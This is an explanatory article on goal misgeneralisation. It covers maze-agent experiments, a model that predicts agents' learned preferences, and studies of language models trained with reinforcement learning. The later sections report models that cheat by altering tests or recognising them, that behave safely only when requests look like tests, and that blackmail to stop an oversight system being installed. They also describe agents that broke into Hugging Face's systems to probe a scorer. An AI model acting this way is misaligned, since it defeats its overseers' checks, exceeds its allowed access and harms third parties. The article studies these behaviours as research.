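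Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, the researchers compared those whose first goal had a given feature with otherwise identical agents whose first goal had a different one. The feature's score was much higher when it had been part of the first goal, even though the second stage never rewarded it.

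This persistence is easy to explain if the second stage contains only red crosses. An agent that still has a preference for blue diamonds loses no reward there, so training does not penalise the preference. Although the second reward is correct and the agent earns it, the agent can still turn towards a blue diamond when one reappears.

The third finding is that when two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the training stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. When an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses, the second stage strengthened its preference for red, and it came to value crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. Brown and Young found no strong order effect when the two goals had nothing in common.

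Brown and Young note that their results are consistent with networks losing some of their ability to learn as training continues. A general loss does not fully explain the weak preference for crosses, though, because two-stage agents whose first goal shared nothing with the second learned the new features much better after training for just as long. An agent that already goes to red things can earn most of the second reward without learning about crosses.

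*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar effect from animal psychology. Animals that already associate one cue, such as a flash of light, with food sometimes fail to associate a new, equally predictive cue with food.

### Why colour won in 2022

Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference, for the yellow gem over the red line. The image size accounts for part of the difference. Their mazes had up to 25 by 25 squares, and the game shrank each one to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent saw it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined 100 such levels and found that the shrinking erased the line in about half of them and the gem in about 20 per cent. When visible, each object covered only one to four pixels, which gave the agent very little information about its shape. Brown and Young, by contrast, drew every maze square at 16 by 16 pixels.

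Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the experiment in 5-by-5 mazes, where the shapes were clear. Most of their 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so image size cannot be the whole explanation. When the line was green instead, many of the agents chose it.

The researchers attribute these choices to the colour channel through which each agent detects its target, but this is only a partial explanation. On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a red and a green line, which indicates the channel it relies on, accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often agents chose the gem over the red line. In another test, 100 agents trained on a red line had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem. They split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not explain why. The red, blue and green in Brown and Young's tests each use a single channel, so none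 of their colours contains another in the way that yellow contains red.

The choice of objects matters as well. In the model that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, each feature has a number for how strongly it drives generalisation:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The four shapes average 6.2 and the three colours 3.6. Most of this gap comes from one unusually strong shape, the cross, and one unusually weak colour, black. Without them, the averages are 5.3 and 4.7. A study that used diamonds in red and blue might well have concluded that colour usually wins over shape.

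Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, and cite two earlier studies of image classifiers. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) found that models trained on a large collection of photographs tended to group objects by shape, though the strength of this tendency varied greatly between models that differed only in their random seed. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), the shape bias came from training a network on names organised by shape. The study describes colour as much simpler to learn, because a network needs only one pixel of the right colour to recognise it.

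Two further studies came closer to the maze setup by testing networks on images in which colour and shape predicted the answer equally well. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a convolutional network favoured colour and represented shape less clearly in some layers than it had before training. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that a convolutional network and two other designs favoured colour much more than any other cue on simple drawn shapes. Convolutional networks therefore have no general preference for shape, and the particular objects and their visibility better explain the maze results.

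Differences in network design and training may still contribute. Langosco and colleagues used a residual network, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it, and trained it for 200 million steps with varied background textures. Brown and Young used a simpler network with three convolutional layers and trained it much more briefly. Training both networks on the same objects would show how much these differences matter.

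### Simulating an agent's training

Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training changes them. It describes each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 elsewhere. The object's value to the agent is

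v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of numbers that is the same for every agent. S determines how quickly each feature gains value, and how far training on one feature affects the value of others. The probability that the simulated agent goes to a lone object, rather than to nothing, is

Π = e^v / (1 + e^v).

For each training stage, the method changes w in small steps to increase

J = Π + τh(Π), where h(Π) = −Π log Π − (1 − Π) log(1 − Π).

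The first term increases as the agent reaches its goal more often. The second, the entropy, is largest when Π is one half, so it discourages complete certainty. The slope of J with respect to w is

(1 − τv) · Π(1 − Π) · Sᵀφ,

which is zero when v = 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so training on a goal raises its value to about 1.43 and then stops, at which point the simulated agent goes to the goal 81 per cent of the time.

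A second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced. If a stage includes a distractor, the updates also move w away from the distractor's features, by an amount that grows with how often the simulated agent chooses it. These updates let a level that separates two goals correct a preference. After the last stage, the method predicts that the agent will choose test object A, test object B or neither in the proportions e^(v_A) to e^(v_B) to 1.

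Brown and Young adjusted S, τ and the starting value of w, 57 numbers in all, until the predictions matched the observed choices as closely as possible. The fitted method can predict a new agent's preferences from only the list of goals and distractors in its training.

The simulation reproduces the effect of a shared feature. With the published fitted numbers, and each stage run until the values stop changing, the three features have these values:

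| Simulated training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −0.19 | −0.75 | 1.63 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | 0.76 | −0.71 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

An object's value is the sum of its two features' values. After the agent trains on red diamonds, a red cross's value is 0.67 − 0.71 = −0.04 and has to rise by only 1.47 to reach 1.43. Without this first stage, it starts at about −1.38 and has to rise by 2.82. The cross feature gets about two-thirds of the increase in both cases, so its value rises much less when the agent already values red.

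After both stages, the red diamond has a value of 1.86 and the red cross 1.43. The model therefore predicts that an agent most recently trained with rewards for red crosses would still choose a red diamond over a red cross about 60 per cent of the time when it reached either. If the red cross was the intended goal, this would be goal misgeneralisation with a correct reward in both stages.

### How good the predictions are

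Brown and Young scored each prediction by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the two differ. They compared the full method with simpler versions and with a guess that gives both objects and "neither" equal probability. They tested each version on training histories that it had not been fitted to:

| Version | Held-out quarter of histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
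|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The middle column shows the strongest test, because a method fitted only on one-stage agents has no examples of how one goal affects the learning of another. Its error was still half that of the equal guess. The held-out quarter is a weaker test because it resembles the histories used for fitting, with the same 12 goals in other combinations.

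Ignoring the first stage made the predictions clearly worse, whereas ignoring the order of the stages hardly affected them on the held-out quarter. At least on average, then, what an agent has trained on matters much more than the order. Brown and Young say that order effects are real but account for little of the variation, and that their method may not yet capture these effects fully.

On the data used for fitting, the full method's error was 0.151. Scores calculated separately for each agent and object, directly from the agent's choices, gave an error of 0.092, and separate scores for each agent and feature gave 0.125. The difference between the last two errors suggests that agents have some preferences for combinations, such as red crosses, that adding a colour score to a shape score cannot express. When Brown and Young added such combinations to a version with no other effects between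 features, its predictions improved but were still worse than the full method's.

Excluding near-ties, the full method picked the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of cases. This fell to 79.03 per cent when the researchers left out episodes that ended at neither object and compared only the two objects' shares. The second figure is the fairer measure of how well the method ranks goals, because the first partly reflects how well it predicts whether the agent will reach either object.

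Each training history was also run with only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar histories work much like repeated runs, which is reasonable for averages such as the strength of the cross. But an unusual preference in a single agent could still come from either its history or chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents that differed only in their seed, so a prediction based on training history alone would be the same for all of them. Yet just one was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line after training on a white line.

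The method also depends on someone listing the relevant features in advance. Colour and shape were the only candidates in these mazes because the researchers had randomised everything else. The same ten features do not include the corner in the cheese maze, so the method could not have used them to predict that the mouse would go there.

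## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

The game-playing agents started from random weights and trained on published rewards. A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, so it begins reinforcement learning with skills and habits that did not come from the reward. It also follows instructions, so odd behaviour in a test may come from the wording of the prompt. Its reward is often imperfect or unpublished, so an outsider may be unable to check whether the reward was correct, which is the condition that separates goal misgeneralisation from reward misspecification.

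Training works much as it does in a game. The prompt is the observation, each word or part of a word the model writes is a move, and the reward usually comes once, at the end of the response. Several of the experiments below use GRPO, an algorithm with no critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. If every response in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

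### InstructGPT and Gopher

OpenAI fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, producing InstructGPT. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the original GPT-3 continued with more questions, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical advice. Shah and colleagues speculate that InstructGPT's training contained few harmful questions. If so, always giving an informative answer would have earned nearly the same reward as giving one unless the question was harmful.

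They list this only as a possible example, because OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. If the labellers would have preferred a polite refusal, the model learned the wrong goal from correct feedback. If they would have preferred the advice, the reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labellers disagreed with each other about such answers. With an even split, the average reward would favour neither response, and neither diagnosis would fit well.

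Perfect labels would not have removed the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that an agent trained on labels that are always correct might learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal until the agent meets a case that the engineer would label incorrectly.

The other early example involved no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. In each, the computer asked the user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6 before answering 8. Its arithmetic was correct, and its behaviour in all these cases fits the rule "ask at least one question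 before answering". The prompt fully explains this behaviour, since none of the ten dialogues showed an answer without a question. The example is therefore little evidence of how a training reward affects a model.

In other strange situations, as with the news summariser, language models looked competent in some ways but behaved too oddly for the team to attribute any simple goal to them.

### When the right answer is always A

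Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close counterpart to CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. The right answer could be in any position in one training set, but was always option A in the other. Models were rewarded for choosing the right letter and for using the required format, but not for their reasoning. The reward for a right answer was always given correctly, but in the second set a model could earn it by choosing A without reading the question.

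The researchers trained ten models from three families and tested them on 135 new questions with the answers in random positions. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 67 per cent correctly and chose A 33 per cent of the time. After training on the biased set, it chose A 99 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell to 26 per cent, about the level of guessing. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept their high accuracy, possibly because a model that already solves nearly every question earns the same reward for all its responses, which leaves GRPO nothing to reinforce. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B could also solve most of the questions.

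The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so Mishra and colleagues could check whether they had kept their mathematical skill. In one case, a biased Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another (option D) but then chose A. The researchers counted such cases in two ways. A program compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, and a second language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the share of test questions on which the reasoning was right but the choice was wrong, with the program's figure first and the judge's second.

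| Model | Ordinary training | Biased training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% / 11.4% | 28.6% / 42.7% | 17.8% / 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% / 5.7% | 19.3% / 65.9% | 0% / 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% / 2.5% | 1.7% / 5.4% | 0% / 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% / 2.2% | 15.6% / 29.1% | 1.2% / 11.1% |

A model that always chose A would be wrong on only about three-quarters of the questions, so the judge's 65.9 per cent is close to the maximum. The program's count for the same model is less than a third of that, which leaves the true rate uncertain, but both measures rose steeply. These cases are more direct evidence of retained skill than most of the game experiments provide, because the model shows the skill in the same response in which it fails. The program found few such cases in the smallest models, and a lack of competence may explain their errors.

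The order of training may have encouraged the split between reasoning and choice. The models first learned to give only a letter, then to give a letter followed by reasoning, and only in the last stage to reason first. For most of the training, they had to choose before reasoning, and choosing A was much easier than solving the problem in one step. A habit of choosing A could have survived into the last stage, as early preferences did in the maze agents that trained on two goals in turn. Training a model to reason first from the start would test this.

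The biased versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B also favoured option A on unrelated questions. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, they chose A 72 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 per cent after ordinary training. The researchers also asked the model to choose between killing people for money (option A) and honest work (option B) as a career. The biased model chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 samples, but never chose it when the researchers swapped the options. Given the same prompt, the model with ordinary training chose killing only 4 per cent of the time, so the prompt does not explain these results.

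"Choose A" therefore predicts the most susceptible models' behaviour in very different tests, but it is hardly a goal. A fixed response that ignores the question is close to a pure device under Definition 2.1. It also fails Shah and colleagues' requirement that the model perform a non-trivial task well. The reward was correct and the skill stayed intact in some models, as goal misgeneralisation requires, but the learned behaviour is even more like a reflex than CoinRun's "move right". The triviality objection also applies in full, because the answer was A in every training question.

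Retraining for 200 steps with the answers in random positions stopped some models from favouring A, but not others. Two of the three retrained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84 per cent of the questions from other subjects. Two retrained versions of Llama 3.2 3B did so on more than 70 per cent, although on the maths test the program found hardly any cases where they reasoned correctly but chose the wrong answer. A developer who retested such a model only on maths could wrongly conclude that it no longer favoured A.

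### Failures that look similar

Some experiments with a similar design produce a loss or lack of skill instead. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained a Qwen2.5-3B model on maths problems whose prompts contained a hint that gave away the answer. The model learned to copy the hint, and it failed when they removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one. The wrong-hint test clearly shows that the model relied on the hint. But the model did not show that it had the mathematical skill to solve the problems without the hint, so by Shah and colleagues' definition this is not goal misgeneralisation unless a little tuning would bring that skill out.

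*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a case that an observer could easily take for a wrong goal. Language models had to steer across an island to a goal square, losing 1 point per step, and most of them learned to head for the water. Entering the water ended the episode, so it cost fewer points than wandering about until time ran out. The models were competently heading for the wrong place, but they were already doing so in training and scoring badly there. They had failed to find the good solution, which is different from finding it and then misapplying it in a new environment. (One run of a larger model, with 14 billion weights, did learn to reach the goal.)

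### Alice and Bob

The models that always chose A missed reward they could have earned on the test questions, but arguably they had never needed to do anything else. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with a correct reward can also destroy good behaviour a model already had.

The researchers first taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to respond as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. The same questions appeared under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample responses, Gemma responded as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using only questions under label A, rewarding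 correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent under label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero under label B.

A simplified calculation explains why. Suppose the model is a fixed set of characters and training can change only how often each one responds. Character i has a probability wᵢ, set by an adjustable number ηᵢ, and earns an average reward rᵢ on the training questions. The model's average reward is

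J = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, with wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ηⱼ),

and the slope of J with respect to ηᵢ is wᵢ(rᵢ − J). If Alice is right 63 per cent of the time and Bob always refuses, then at equal probabilities J is 0.315. The slope is 0.5 × (0.63 − 0.315), or about +0.16, for Alice and −0.16 for Bob. Training therefore favours Alice until Bob disappears, and Bob was the only character who answered under label B. The reward under label B does not enter the calculation at all.

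The model's behaviour fits this account. By the end of training it almost always responded as Alice, although the reward never mentioned the names. In preliminary tests that sampled the model's responses at random, accuracy under label A doubled from 30 to 60 per cent, as it should if Alice had gone from half of the responses to all of them. (The main figures come from always taking the model's most probable output, which exaggerates small differences between the characters at the start.)

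The reward was correct, and the questions were identical, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the result. However, refusing to answer does not demonstrate skill. A variation by Barzdukas and colleagues tests for skill by having each character give the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. A character can do this reliably only by working out the correct letter first. Training under either label again worsened performance under the other.

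The demonstration is limited because the researchers trained the bad behaviour into the model themselves. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to refuse under one label or the other, and reinforcement learning only selected between these two policies. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as an existence proof rather than a picture of natural failures. The result still shows how a reward can strengthen a behaviour that it never scores, a question that could not arise in the experiments with random starting weights. If a pretrained model's habits are linked, rewarding one can also strengthen the others.

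Another version used dates in place of the labels. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. If a developer kept retraining such a model on recent work, it would always underperform on the next year's tasks, even though each round of training seemed to succeed.

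### Habits that a faulty reward taught

Much of the recent evidence about misbehaving language models concerns training in which the reward was wrong. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games that its researchers and the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab presented at ICML in 2026. In three of them, models could clearly exploit the scoring by claiming that their own answers were correct when audits were rare, writing summaries that merely shared words with a reference text, or altering the field that held their score.

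The remaining game is closer to goal misgeneralisation. The models received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles, and learned to behave safely when a request resembled a test and unsafely when it resembled ordinary use. If training had rewarded only safe behaviour, and harmful requests had always come in the formal style of an auditor, the models would have learned a proxy even though the reward was correct. But according to IBM Research, the models found the strategy by chance, received a reward for it and then used it more. If they received that reward for obeying harmful requests in an informal style, training directly reinforced the unsafe behaviour they later showed.

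Training on a faulty reward can also produce misbehaviour far beyond what the reward reinforced. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and to reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They altered the test cases of 103 coding problems so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at two ways to cheat: ending the program before the tests ran, and writing code that recognised the tests and returned the expected outputs. Models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100 per cent of the time by the end of training.

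The researchers then tested these models in situations unrelated to coding. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop a company from installing a system that would detect its misbehaviour. In another, a trading assistant could gain influence by fabricating evidence against a colleague. Misbehaviour rose as models learned to cheat, but it did not rise in training runs where they never learned to cheat or in an environment patched so that the cheats did not work.

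The cheating is reward misspecification, because the tests rewarded it. The blackmail is harder to classify, because training never rewarded it and the goal "pass the tests" doesn't predict it. A broader description, such as "act like a model that breaks rules", predicts more of the behaviour but is much less specific about what the model will try to achieve. It is more reasonable to describe the blackmail as the spread of a habit than as the competent pursuit of a proxy. The definition of goal misgeneralisation also excludes it, because the feedback was wrong from the start.

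The two phenomena do share a mechanism. Jose and Stastny told some models during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models also cheated, but their misbehaviour elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. The reward and the behaviour it reinforced were the same in both conditions, but the instruction changed whether cheating counted as obeying the prompt or defying it. It thereby resolved an ambiguity in the training data, which left open why the model was cheating, much as CoinRun's levels left open why the agent was running right. The remedy is not yet dependable, since Golechha and colleagues, as Jose and Stastny note, found no measurable benefit from it in other models.

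Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model the same view of cheating before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than the models without this preparation, with overall misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs. A model's stated view of an action is therefore poor evidence of how it will generalise from a reward for that action.

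If the patched environment kept the wrong test cases, its models could hardly ever have earned a reward and would have learned very little. The comparison would then not separate the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of learning anything at all. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) helps address this problem by comparing two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that trained on programming tasks. One copy had a grader that did not detect when the model modified the tests, and by the end of training it was cheating about 80 per cent of the time. Its scores for deception and for sabotaging oversight rose during training, while those of the other copy fell.

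Reinforcement learning may only amplify cheating that a model has already learned. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) used number puzzles that let them check separately whether a solution passed the tests and whether it was mathematically correct. When as little as 1 per cent of the examples for supervised fine-tuning contained cheating, the models learned to cheat, and later reinforcement learning made the cheating more common. This resembles the selection of Alice over Bob, except that here the behaviour that spread was directly rewarded. An investigator who looked only at the reinforcement learning would find the faulty reward but miss where the cheating came from.

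### Correct outcomes, suspicious reasoning

Removing every reward for cheating may not stop a model from learning to cheat. The forum post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports a supervised experiment in which the researchers prompted a model to cheat on coding problems, kept only the responses that did not cheat, and trained on these without the prompt to cheat. GPT-4o nevertheless became more likely to cheat. The final training set had only 146 examples, and one of the researchers checked many of them by hand. Although the responses did not cheat, about half of their written reasoning mentioned the test cases, and about a third stated an intention to pass them.

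The post's readers disagreed about whether this is goal misgeneralisation. One saw it as a familiar case of a policy earning high reward for the wrong reasons. Another replied that a proxy normally helps earn the reward, whereas the tendency to cheat did not help in this training and the model seemed to have picked it up as a reflex. The second reader has the better argument, because the model copied a way of thinking that happened to accompany the approved answers, and it seems unnecessary to describe it as pursuing a goal. The effect also depended on how often a model cheated before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after the same training.

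For the same reason, a few tests that resemble the training data cannot establish what a model is pursuing. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a model about the size of o4-mini that was trained on some 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving badly, and another that was trained on documents about good behaviour. After further training in reasoning, the two models still scored differently on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but their average scores on a set of more realistic tasks, in which they acted as agents, were not significantly different. Someone who used only the multiple-choice questions would have attributed dispositions to the models that hardly affected their behaviour elsewhere.

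### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It judged that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

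The agents may have learned to pursue a high score instead of the task. They were clearly competent, and many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. An impossible task works like a distinguishing level because an agent pursuing the task honestly can only report failure, while one pursuing a high score can still look for another way to satisfy the scorer.

But the agents' motive in July does not show what earlier training had rewarded, because the same motive could have arisen in at least three ways. If earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for fooling a scorer, the reward would be at fault, and the agents would have been repeating what they had learned. If training had rewarded only work that was really done, satisfying the scorer and doing the task would have earned the same reward, and the incident would be goal misgeneralisation. The agents' immediate circumstances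 could also have contributed, since they knew they would be scored and were reading messages from other agents who were already looking for ways to cheat.

METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs that reinforced it. The most direct test would be to correct the suspect rewards, repeat the training and see whether the behaviour disappears, as Jose and Stastny did on a small scale, but this would be very expensive for a leading model. Examining the old rewards would be cheaper, but they may be as inconsistent as InstructGPT's labels, with some runs rewarding an attempt to fool the scorer and others penalising it.
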